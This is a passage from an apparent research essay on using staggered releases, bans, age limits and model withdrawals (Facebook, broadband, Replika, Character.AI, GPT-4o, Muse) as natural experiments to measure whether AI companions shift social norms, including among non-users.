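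The result also depends on the first and last groups. Without the first, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040, and is no longer statistically significant. Dropping the last group also makes the original estimate insignificant. The original estimate could still be right, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.059 runs from about −0.02 to 0.14. But the loss of significance means that most of the useful information comes from comparing the least similar colleges.

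Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low. Its students had Facebook the longest, and the effect seems to grow with time and to be larger for students at higher risk of mental illness. Eckles accepts this as an argument about the size of the average effect, but points out that if the first group was at higher risk to begin with, there is more reason to doubt that, without Facebook, it would have followed the same trend as the others.

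Both sides have a point, and a second analysis in the study partly avoids the problem. It compares students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been able to use Facebook for different numbers of semesters. This comparison doesn't assume that Harvard and a community college share a trend. But students with longer access tend to be further into their degrees, and researchers have to assume that this alone doesn't explain the difference.

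The choice of estimator also matters. In the comments below the post, Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who noticed that the standard regression's event-study plot showed no significant effect of Facebook, while three newer methods, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, did. One would expect this difference if the effect grew over time, as in the example of the towns, because the newer methods correct the error that a growing effect causes. But they depend on parallel trends as much as the old one does. Eckles worries that the trends may not have been parallel, and the margins of error before Facebook's arrival were wide enough to hide a difference.

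### Two studies of broadband

Two studies of broadband internet and social life reached different conclusions. Both relied on accidents in the telephone network.

*Surfing Alone?* (Stefan Bauernschuster, Oliver Falck and Ludger Woessmann, 2014) studied how broadband affected social life in Germany. In the 1990s, the state-owned telephone company laid modern fibre-optic lines in parts of East Germany. These lines couldn't carry DSL, the technology that brought broadband to most German homes over copper wires, so some households in those areas struggled to get broadband ten years later. The paper linked data on the network to a long-running panel study of German households and found no evidence that broadband reduced people's social contacts or civic engagement. Some measures, including children's social activities, improved with broadband.

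In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2022), Andrea Geraci and three colleagues used the fact that British broadband was slower in homes with longer wires to the local telephone exchange. Engineers had laid out that network in the 1930s for voice calls, for which distance mattered little. Using British household panel data, they found that faster internet reduced civic and political engagement. For every 1.8 km closer to the exchange, involvement in political parties fell by about 19%. Contact with friends and family did not change significantly.

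Neither study found harm to friendship, but they disagree about whether people stopped volunteering or taking part in politics. One possible reason is timing, since the German study covers the 2000s and the British one runs well into the 2010s, when people had far more to do online. Another is that the German study compares households with and without broadband, while the British one mainly compares connection speeds, and a fast connection may keep more people home from evening meetings than a slow one does. The effect may also really differ between the countries. Two studies aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

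Designs like these can magnify small differences between areas, a weakness that the Facebook study largely avoids. The accident changes whether some households have broadband, but many others would have it, or not have it, anyway. Suppose that 60% of households with copper lines have broadband, compared with 50% of those with fibre, and that people in the copper areas see friends 0.01 standard deviations less often. Dividing by the 10-point difference in access, as in the persuasion experiment, gives an estimated effect of broadband itself of 0.1 standard deviations. But the division also multiplies by ten any difference between the areas in how often people see friends that has nothing to do with the internet. If the company laid fibre mainly on new housing estates, for example, a tiny difference between estates and older streets could look like a substantial effect of broadband.

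### What made these studies possible

None of these researchers persuaded anyone to run an experiment. They found records that somebody else had made for another purpose.

| Technology | Where the outcomes came from | Why some places got it earlier or faster | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable television in India, 2001–2003 | Survey of ageing in villages | Entrepreneurs expected more customers | 2009 |
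| Globo in Brazil, 1965–1991 | National census | Political favours, but richer areas first | 2012 |
| Facebook in the United States, 2004–2006 | Survey of student health | The company chose which colleges to open next | 2022 |
| Broadband in Germany, 2000s | Household panel | Fibre lines that couldn't carry DSL | 2014 |
| Broadband in Britain, 2000s and 2010s | Household panels | Distance from exchanges planned in the 1930s | 2022 |

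In each case, either data collection was under way before the technology had reached everyone, or people could reconstruct the past accurately, as with the birth years of Brazilian children. Attitudes are much harder to reconstruct. Researchers who rely on existing surveys are limited to the questions already in them. The Brazilian census had no questions on attitudes, and none of the five studies had a full set of questions about what people do, what they approve of and what they think others approve of. Nobody added such questions to a large survey for television, but someone could do so now for AI companions.

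How far to trust these results depends on why the technology reached different places at different times. The German and British accidents are the most convincing, because nobody planned them with broadband or social life in mind. Political patronage in Brazil comes next. Cable in India and Facebook at American colleges are weaker, because somebody chose where the technology would go first, for reasons that might be related to attitudes or mental health. Eckles understands that Facebook gave priority to colleges where a rival seemed likely to appear. Researchers who can't find an accident should at least find out who set the order and why, and then check whether similar places that got the technology at different dates followed the same trend.

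The technology also reached whole communities, which matters because a norm exists only in a group, so comparing whole places comes closer to measuring it than comparing individuals. Braghieri and colleagues contrast their study with experiments that paid individuals to use Facebook less. Someone who leaves Facebook while all their friends stay on it may feel left out, but students at a college without Facebook don't have that problem. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook also captures the effects students have on one another. In India, Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that women's say in the household increased even in homes without a television, although some of those women may have been watching at a neighbour's.

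But comparing places leaves few units, even when a study surveys many people. A study of 5,000 people in two cities has two units, and interviewing more people there won't show whether the cities would have diverged anyway. A survey team with a fixed budget does better to interview 20 people in each of 250 places than 250 people in each of 20 places.

The results came late. The article on Facebook appeared 16 years after the site opened to the public, when it had changed so much that the researchers warned against applying their estimates to later features. Little of that delay was necessary. The effect on students was visible within a few semesters, and the survey had been running all along. What took time was for somebody to ask the question, assemble the dates and obtain the data. Researchers can do much of this in advance:

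- **Dates.** They can record when and where each version of a technology became available as it happens. Braghieri and colleagues had to assemble 775 dates long afterwards.
- **Location and timing in surveys.** They can agree with survey organisations on secure access to the exact place and week of each interview. Without it, the Facebook researchers lost most of the differences in timing between colleges.
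- **Analysis plan.** They can publish in advance how they will build each index and which subgroups they will compare. That would have settled most of the argument about the 18 versions of the Indian index and the 54 tests.
- **Raw data and wording.** They can keep both. The raw answers to the Indian survey no longer exist, so nobody can now check how the original team turned them into variables, and the mistake about the dowry question came to light only because the figures for Tamil Nadu looked odd.

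However well researchers prepare, a staggered design can detect only effects that appear before the technology reaches the last places. That window was two and a half years for Facebook and more than twenty for Brazilian television. The effects in these studies appeared within months or a few years. Media may change people that quickly, or the comparison groups may not have lasted long enough to show slower effects. If an expectation takes ten years to shift and a technology reaches everybody in three, the event-study plot will end before the change becomes visible.

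## Finding usable natural experiments in AI deployment data

Companies usually release a new AI product to some people before others, and regulators sometimes force them to withdraw one. Researchers can then compare people whose access changed with people whose access didn't, much as the arrival of cable television let them compare Indian villages with and without it. They have already used several of these events to study how AI affects writing, online forums and university grades. Those outcomes can change within weeks and leave records, but people's expectations of friends change more slowly and leave no such records. Most of the events that have affected AI companions so far were too brief, or changed too few people's habits, to reveal a shift in norms.

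### Petitions, forums and grades

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had it from 2 October, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) ran a difference-in-differences analysis on 279,131 petitions from before the tool existed and from those eleven weeks. With the tool, the median petition became about 54 words (49%) longer, and petitions became more like one another. They were no more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

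The comparison depends heavily on one country. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which may have changed what Australians petitioned about. A referendum is unlikely to explain a gap of 49%, and the results were consistent when the researchers added New Zealand and India as comparison countries. But researchers using an attitude survey to detect a difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation could easily mistake a referendum's effect for an effect of AI.

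The change appeared at once because the tool produced much of the text the researchers measured. They estimate that it generated more than half of the petitions from people with access to it. Norms take longer to change, because people first have to change what they expect and then notice that others have changed too.

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, provided a natural experiment through staggered bans on AI rather than staggered releases. By April 2023, 18 of its communities had banned AI-generated content. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) matched them with similar communities that had no ban. After a ban, people asked 13% more questions, but the share of questions that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only in communities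 outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

People also wrote longer and more sociable posts after a ban, which is closer to a change in how people treat one another than anything in the Change.org study. The weakness is that each community chose whether to ban AI. A forum whose members value human conversation may be more likely both to ban AI and to attract questions without a ban. Matching on size and activity doesn't remove that difference. Ma and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Zheng, which found that questions fell after bans, but its sample was mostly programming questions, so the result may not apply to other kinds of community.

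ChatGPT reached students everywhere at about the same time in November 2022, so researchers could not compare places that got it earlier with places that got it later. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared courses instead. They used the records of 138,386 students at an American university from 2016 to 2025, and calculated how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work that students could do with AI, such as take-home essays. If students were letting ChatGPT do the work, grades should have risen more in courses that relied on such work than in courses with supervised exams.

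They found no robust effect on grades, and could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Studies at a university in Israel and another in Texas found that grades rose more in the susceptible courses, but most of the differences between the three sets of estimates could be due to chance.

The pandemic made the estimate hard to interpret. From 2020, courses relied more on take-home work and probably graded more leniently, and they were still returning to normal when ChatGPT appeared. The researchers therefore calculated the effect twice, once assuming the pandemic's influence had ended and once assuming it was permanent, and drew conclusions only where the two results agreed. Studies of friendship need the same check, because the pandemic also changed how often people saw their friends. Teachers were also moving back towards supervised assessment, which may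 have hidden part of ChatGPT's effect. Friends may similarly adapt to companions, for example by replying faster.

The clearest case of people losing access is Italy, where an order from the data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in April 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used public GitHub activity to compare software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in total. Developers who lost ChatGPT produced 6.4% less. An earlier study of the ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before and after it began, and found no overall effect on output. That window may have been too short to detect a change in how much code people write, and even the full four weeks was too short for a change in what they expect of their friends.

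Countries where ChatGPT has never been available allow a longer comparison. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) makes this comparison, again with GitHub data. But countries without ChatGPT, such as China, also restrict much else online and have their own AI companions.

### Replika's role-play and its sign-up date

On 3 February 2023 the Italian authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. On 24 March it restored the feature for users who had signed up before 1 February.

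*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 of 3,072) before the removal to 0.65% (63 of 9,721) afterwards. Negative posts also became more common, which did not happen at the same time of year in 2022 or after a different Replika update.

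These figures describe the forum, not its members' health. The number of posts a day quadrupled, so many of the later posts probably came from upset people who would otherwise not have posted. There was also no untreated group, because the company had changed the product in every country. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation. They could have compared these users with people on Reddit who didn't use Replika, as Yuan and colleagues did, but they would still have been measuring distress rather than norms.

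The restoration of role-play offers a better comparison, which no study seems to have used. Somebody who joined on 31 January could get role-play back, and somebody who joined on 1 February could not. Neither could have chosen a date with this in mind, because the Italian order came later. Economists call comparing people just on either side of such a cutoff a regression discontinuity design. The study would be small, because anyone who joined after 3 February signed up for a different product, which leaves only two days of sign-ups after the cutoff. It would also need data from Replika's maker, since only the company knows who those users are.

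The Italian order applied only to Italy, so researchers could also have compared Italy with its neighbours, as Bonabi and colleagues did for ChatGPT. But Replika has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and few Italians in an ordinary survey would ever have opened it. The authority's €5 million fine in 2025 is not a usable natural experiment, because a fine does not by itself change anybody's access.

### Character.AI's age limit

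Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* on 29 October that Character.AI would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the change took effect on that date.

The November 2025 age limit lets researchers compare people just under 18 with people just over it, but many people also leave school, move away or start work at 18, and all of these affect friendships. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing the gap between 17- and 18-year-olds before the limit with the gap afterwards. Suppose that beforehand, 50% of 17-year-olds and 46% of 18-year-olds thought a good friend should reply the same evening, and that a year later the figures were 47% and 46%. The gap narrowed from 4 points to 1, so the estimated effect of the age limit is −3 points.

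This design is limited because the teenagers most comparable to adults lost access for the shortest time. Someone who was 17 and a half in November 2025 lost access for only six months. Someone who was 14 lost it for almost four years, long enough for expectations to change, but no adults are similar enough to a 14-year-old to serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare 14-year-olds who lost access with 14-year-olds who had never used Character.AI, but that brings back the problem that people choose whether to use a companion.

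ChatGPT may offer a more useful cut-off. OpenAI (2026) says that in most markets it now predicts whether a user is under 18. If the system gives each account a score, adults just on the wrong side of the threshold get the teenage version by mistake, but are otherwise much like adults just on the right side. Comparing these two groups would avoid the problem of leaving school. OpenAI would have to share the scores, and researchers would have to allow for people who proved their age to get the adult version back.

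### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It soon brought the model back for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced a second withdrawal, which took effect on 13 February.

Several studies have examined the first removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats it as a natural experiment but covers only the first 48 hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who mourned the model as they would a friend. Lee and colleagues tracked the mood and topics of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners using an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event and measures how far later data depart from it. All three are informative about attachment, but none could detect a change in norms, because people who post about losing an AI partner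 are a tiny and unusual group, and nobody asked them what they or others expect of human friends.

For about six months, though, paying users could choose GPT-4o and other users could not. A researcher with access to OpenAI's records could have compared paying and non-paying users who had used the model heavily before August 2025. Paying users differ from other users to begin with, and anyone who missed the model enough could start paying, but the comparison would still last much longer than 48 hours.

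Even that would say little about the population. OpenAI reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026.

### State laws, staged releases and outages

Laws may be the best source of variation. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and 10 of those laws contain provisions for minors. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. A law can stay in force for years, which gives norms time to change, and large surveys usually record each respondent's state.

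These laws are difficult to use as natural experiments because they mostly change what a chatbot says, for instance by requiring it to remind people that it is an AI, and few of them stop anyone using one. A company may also make the same change in all fifty states, just as Replika changed its app worldwide after the Italian order. States without a law would then not be a comparison group. Researchers should check for this by running the same test conversations from accounts in different states before they analyse any survey.

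Meta's Muse, a personal agent that manages email and makes purchases, shows how quickly a staged release can end. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, when Canadians couldn't yet download it (Quintet, 2026, *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*). It was available in Canada by 18 September (Blake, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). It reached Britain on 24 November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*) and the European Union on 7 December (Meta, 2026, *Meet Muse*). Americans therefore had Muse ten days before Canadians, eleven weeks before the British and thirteen weeks before most of Europe.

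Eleven weeks was enough for Change.org, but it is hardly enough for people to decide whether they like Muse. Muse is also an agent that books restaurants, not primarily a companion. Staged releases would be more useful if a companion took a year or two to reach the last countries.

Outages are even shorter. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports a diary study of knowledge workers who went without the chatbot, a method that can reveal habits and frustrations but not changed norms. Large outages can also disrupt other services. The Cloudflare failure on 18 November 2025 affected social networks as well as ChatGPT, so people lost some of their usual ways of reaching friends at the same time.

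### Which events suit which designs

| Design and example | Comparison group | Data needed | Main threat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release: Muse | Countries that get it later | Frequent surveys and usage by country | The gap lasts only weeks | Good for quick behaviour, too short for norms |
| Staggered laws: US states | States with no law or a later one | Surveys that record state and date, tests of the product in each state | Companies make the same change everywhere | Best prospect for norms if products really differ |
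| Age cut-off: Character.AI | People just over 18, before and after | Exact ages, earlier use, norm questions | Evasion, and other changes at 18 | Useful for teenage users, weak for whole populations |
| Withdrawal everywhere: Replika, GPT-4o | Users of other companions | Surveys or posts from before the event | Everyone loses it at once | Good for attachment, poor for norms |
| Withdrawal in one country: ChatGPT in Italy | Similar countries | Dated records in each country | Lasts weeks, and people find a way round it | Good for work and other daily behaviour |
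| Outage | The same people on other days | Hourly use and mood | Lasts hours, and may hit other services | Immediate effects only |
| Price or tier change: ChatGPT Go | Countries where the price hasn't changed | Usage by country and subscription | The company picks promising markets first | Worth trying if the price gap lasts a year or more |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India in August 2025 and in Indonesia the next month, then extended it to other countries. Price changes like this have an advantage over launches because they can change how much people use a product that is already available. But the result applies only to people whose use depends on the price, and somebody devoted to a companion would probably pay either price.

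### Why small changes in use need enormous samples

A clean event is still useless if it changes too few people's behaviour. Suppose regular use of a companion shifts some expectation by d = 0.2, about the size of the effect on satisfaction in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. If an event raises the share of regular users by 5 percentage points, the other 95% of people are unaffected, so the average shift across everyone is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

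A study needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them at the usual 5% significance level. If d is 0.01, that is about 157,000 people per group.

| Change in regular use | Average shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.2 | 390 |
| 30 points | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 157,000 |
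| 3 points | 0.006 | 436,000 |
| 0.1 points | 0.0002 | 392 million |

The last row corresponds to the withdrawal of GPT-4o, if everyone who chose it each day had stopped using companions altogether.

Muse is not much better. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) puts its users at more than 11 million in the United States and Canada, or about 3% of the population. If all of them had become regular companion users because of Muse, a study would need the 436,000 people in the fourth row. If only 8% of them use it for companionship, which is Pew's figure for chatbot users in general, the change is about 0.2 percentage points and the study needs more than 70 million people per group, which is more than the population of Britain.

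These figures are too low for most real studies. A difference-in-differences analysis that surveys new people before and after the event needs twice as many people in each group at each survey, because it compares four averages instead of two and each has its own random error. People in the same place also resemble one another, which raises the required number further.

When a study compares only a few places, it may miss an effect no matter how many people it interviews. Suppose researchers compare the 16 states that have chatbot laws with the other 34, and that states' average answers typically drift by about 0.03 standard deviations over the period for unrelated reasons. Even if the researchers interviewed every adult in the country, they could reliably detect only an average shift of about 0.025 standard deviations or more. If regular use shifts each user's answers by 0.2 standard deviations,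 the laws would have to change the share of adults who are regular users by about 13 percentage points to produce a detectable shift. Laws that only require reminders and warnings are unlikely to do that.

Dividing the estimate by the change in use, as in the persuasion experiment, doesn't solve the problem, because when use changes by 5 percentage points, this multiplies both the estimate and its margin of error by 20.

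It helps more to survey people whose behaviour the event is likely to change. Suppose 10% of 17-year-olds used Character.AI before the age limit, close to the 9% that Pew found among American teenagers in 2025. Suppose 30% of those users gave up companions because of the limit, while the rest evaded it or switched to another product. Companion use among all 17-year-olds then falls by 3 points, and a study of the whole age group needs 436,000 people on each side. A study of people who already had an account needs only 4,400, because use among them falls by 30 points.

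Such a study measures only the effect on users, so it can't show whether other teenagers' expectations changed as well. If companions do affect non-users, the average shift across the whole population could also be larger than these calculations assume. Researchers could therefore still study whole populations, but the sample sizes required are a reason to wait for events that change use by tens of percentage points, or to build a panel of existing users before the next such event.

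### Switching, evasion and anticipation

People who lose one companion can often find another. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to software developers, and some users had already started building replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Bonabi and colleagues considered whether Italian developers had switched to another chatbot or used a VPN to appear to be in another country. They concluded that neither had affected their results much, but they were studying April 2023, when ChatGPT had few rivals. Today a ban on one product would change total companion use much less, so researchers have to measure the use of every companion, not only the one that changed.

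Age limits are also easy to evade. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's earlier enforcement as so weak that young people could sign up with a false age. The company promised better checks along with the new limit, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how they would work. Teenagers also have a reason to evade the limit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a user who says that many teenagers use such apps for comfort and creativity rather than sexual content.

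Evasion doesn't ruin the comparison if researchers compare everyone the rule covers with everyone it doesn't, regardless of who actually uses companions. Evasion then makes the difference between the groups smaller but doesn't bias it for or against companions. Comparing teenagers who obeyed the rule with those who evaded it would be a mistake, because the evaders are probably the most attached to their companions.

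Anticipation distorts the baseline. MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) reports that in the weeks before the age limit took effect, the company restricted under-18s' chat time, starting at two hours a day. Suppose the average teenage user chatted for 60 minutes a day before the announcement, 30 minutes in the last week before the limit and 10 minutes afterwards. A researcher who used that last week as the baseline would record a fall of 20 minutes when the true fall was 50. The baseline should come from before the announcement on 29 October. For GPT-4o it should come from before August 2025, because after the first removal users had reason to expect another.

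### When a product reaches everyone at once

ChatGPT was available in most countries from its first day, so researchers can't compare countries that got it early with countries that got it late. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues instead compared more and less exposed courses. Researchers could similarly compare regions or age groups that were more and less likely to take up companions. But the regions that adopted companions fastest may have been changing for other reasons.

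*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) avoids the problem by comparing words instead of places. For each word that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", the researchers built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release, a technique called synthetic control. If people started saying "delve" more often than the comparison predicts, ChatGPT is a likely reason. The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect how often people use the comparison words, so the researchers excluded close synonyms and kept only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do.

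The same idea could work for norms if researchers compare survey questions. Companions might change how quickly people think a friend should reply, but they have little to do with whether people think a friend should return borrowed money. If answers to both questions had moved together for years and then only answers to the first changed, that would be some evidence that companions were responsible. However, messaging apps could produce the same pattern. And if companions changed people's whole idea of friendship, answers to the second question would change too, which would hide part of the effect.

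The slow effects of a global launch are hard to isolate because early data contain too little exposure, and other causes appear by the time more people use the product. The main analysis in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) stops six months after ChatGPT's launch, before most people were using it. The paper also covers 2024 and 2025 but does not attribute its findings for those years to ChatGPT. By then Google had begun to summarise answers above its search results, and Reddit threads had become more prominent in searches. Either change could have affected how much people posted.

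### What companies would have to publish

To use an event as a natural experiment, researchers need to know when it happened and how much it changed people's use of AI companions. Three kinds of records would provide most of this information.

- **Release dates by place and group.** For every product and major feature, companies should publish when it became available in each country or state, to which ages and on which subscriptions. The record should include tests on a fraction of users. Corpus and colleagues had to leave out 26 weeks of data and 82,504 petitions because Change.org was testing its tool at the time and they didn't know who had it.
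- **Usage counts by area.** Each month, companies should publish how many people in each region used the product, and how many used it for companionship. Anthropic already publishes how heavily each country and American state uses Claude relative to its population. Without counts for companionship, nobody can tell whether an event changed use by 30 points or by 0.1. Companies can protect privacy by leaving out areas with few users.
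- **Version histories.** Companies should list every change to how the product behaves, with its date. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives exact dates for when each model left ChatGPT, including a later one for some business customers, but doesn't describe how the models' manner changed. For Replika, the researchers behind *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) had to rely partly on a log of updates that users had compiled themselves.

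Companies would lose little by publishing release dates and version histories, since their customers can see most of these changes. Regional usage is more sensitive because rivals want it, but companies could publish it a year late without harming research on slow effects. They may not do so voluntarily. JCOTS concludes that a lack of public data delayed action on social media, and recommends that legislatures require companies to disclose more about chatbots.

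A company that wanted to help could go further and randomize the order of release. If it introduced a new companion feature in 25 randomly chosen states a year before the other 25, researchers would know why some states came first, and whole communities would get the feature together. Under the same assumption about how states drift apart, the feature would still have to change companion use by about 12 points for a survey to detect an effect of 0.2 on each user.

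## Detecting change among people who do not use AI companions

If a company released a feature to randomly chosen states first, researchers could also see whether companions change people who never use them. Studies that compare users with non-users can miss such a change completely, because they assume companions don't affect non-users.

Suppose surveys in two towns ask whether a good friend should reply the same evening. Many people in the first town use companions, and hardly anyone in the second does.

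| | 2027 | 2031 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town, users | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| First town, non-users | 40% | 44% | +4 points |
| Second town, everyone | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

In the first town, a difference-in-differences comparison of users and non-users gives 4 − 4 = 0 points, which looks like no effect. Comparing the first town with the second shows that both groups moved by 4 points.

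Most methods for estimating effects assume that one person's exposure doesn't change another person's outcome. That is reasonable for a headache pill but not for a social norm. A search for mainstreaming could also miss change among non-users, since it compares heavy users with light ones.

### How an effect could reach non-users

Users may start to treat other people differently. A man who is used to a companion that answers in seconds might complain when his sister takes a day, and she might start replying faster although she has never used an AI companion. If effects spread this way, they should be largest among people close to heavy users.

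Non-users may also change their beliefs about what others do. A teenager who hears that most of her classmates take their problems to an AI might decide that phoning a friend at night is now a burden, even though no friend has complained. Even people who don't know any users could change their beliefs this way. The change should show up first in answers to survey questions about what most people do or approve of.

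Companies and institutions may adapt as well. A messaging app might offer replies drafted by AI, or a university might replace its evening counsellors with a chatbot. Such changes would affect everyone from a particular date, so researchers should record them along with the companions' release dates.

There is some evidence that people's demand for AI depends on how many others they think use it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, studied parents' demand for AI tools for their teenagers' schoolwork. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, about 2,000 parents said what they would pay for a three-month subscription if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their region used AI. They offered $1.83 more for each additional 10 percentage points. Telling parents about possible harm to learning increased their support for a ban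 in schools but did not change what they would pay. Follow-up experiments suggested that social pressure was the cause, because parents' beliefs about the quality of AI barely changed. The pressure to use a companion may be weaker, since companions don't give children the competitive advantage that homework tools do.

### Norm leakage

Gu and colleagues propose the term "norm leakage" for the way habits people learn with AI might carry over into how they talk to and judge other people. Their article includes both experimental results and conjecture, which need to be distinguished.

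The experiments show that brief contact with AI can affect how people later treat others. In the study by Tey and colleagues, people who knew they were working with an AI judged a stranger's work more harshly. Gu and colleagues cite economic games by Harrell and Traeger with 4,171 participants, in which people who had played against uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans. In other experiments, people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish a human wrongdoer, and people who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair a conflict.

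The last result is the most relevant to companions, which rarely refuse to cooperate. But most of these experiments measured only short-term effects, and mainly on the behavior of the person who had used the AI. For a norm to change, the people who interact with AI users would also have to change what they expect.

The conjecture is that such effects build up over months of daily use, that agreeable chatbots strengthen them, and that people become frustrated when others push back in ordinary ways. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this happens, and they describe ways it might not. Some people may practise patience with AI, and others may give blunt commands only to chatbots and speak to their friends as they always have.

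### What students would pay for everyone to leave social media

Research on social media offers better evidence that a technology can affect people who don't use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram. Students repeatedly chose between keeping the platform and giving it up for four weeks in exchange for a sum of money. The researchers told them that a computer might select one of their choices to be carried out, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

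| Average value of four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if only they leave | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Users, if all participating students at their university leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Non-users, if all participating students who use it leave | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

A researcher who had only the first row would conclude that the platforms benefit their users and have no effect on anyone else. The other rows suggest that many students use them because others do, and that non-users feel worse off because the platforms exist. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that among Instagram users who wished their whole network could leave, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Students valued map apps even when they considered everyone's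 use together, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the results for the platforms.

The prices are predictions, because the mass deactivation never took place. The researchers had promised to run it only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and they didn't manage this anywhere. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. The figure for Instagram non-users could be far off because it comes from 25 people, compared with 336 for TikTok.

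The study measured how well off people felt but did not measure norms. Companions are also more private than social media, so non-users miss fewer jokes and invitations. But the same method would work if researchers asked non-users what they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone in their year at college to give up companions for a month. Some might pay because their friends no longer confide in them. Others might want compensation because, without companions, their friends would rely on them more.

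### ChatGPT's words in human speech

The clearest measured case of people picking up habits from AI is vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* compared the use of "delve" with that of words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues have since expanded the study's data to 737,083 hours of podcasts. To exclude scripted speech, they kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and used a program trained on human ratings to pick out spontaneous conversation. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" became about 44% more common than expected from the comparison words. Its use later fell below the original level, after the media had made it famous as an AI word and OpenAI's newer models had stopped using it so often.

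Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people chatted briefly with a chatbot that tended to use certain words. After an unrelated task, participants' use of those words was 36 percentage points higher, and only 15 of them had noticed the chatbot's word choices. AI can therefore change people's vocabulary without their noticing, at least within one session.

A separate test of unscripted speech found a smaller and less consistent change. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 11 million words from science and technology podcasts recorded mostly in 2019 to 2021 with 11 million from 2023 to 2025. Words that AI overuses became about 23% more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. But "realm", which ChatGPT also overuses, became significantly less common, and the rise in "align" may only reflect more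 talk about aligning AI with human values.

Uses of "delve" rose by 47% in this test, from roughly 32 to 47. The rise was not statistically significant because the counts were too small to rule out chance, so it doesn't contradict the larger study.

Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were already becoming more popular before 2022, so ChatGPT may have sped up an existing trend. Their study also had no counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues partly address both problems. They used comparison words as a counterfactual, and they didn't find the same shift when they repeated the analysis with false release dates.

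Neither podcast study recorded who used ChatGPT, so neither can separate change among non-users from change among users. Podcast hosts who talk about technology are probably heavy users themselves. The linguist Emily Bender has argued, plausibly, that people who avoid AI still pick up its wording from emails and websites (Fortune, 2025). Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one source talks to many people, and the source's preferred word also reached people who had no contact with it. The simulation shows that such spread is possible if people copy one another, but not how much of it occurs. Researchers could find out by recording the everyday speech of non-users and comparing those who live with heavy users to those who don't.

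Words are also easier to change than expectations. People could stop saying "delve" as soon as it became embarrassing, but someone who has come to expect instant replies may not realise that the expectation is new.

### Designs that measure spillover

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as schools or towns, to get a technology or go without it. Comparing the groups measures the technology's full effect, including the effects people have on one another, but not how much of the change occurred among non-users.

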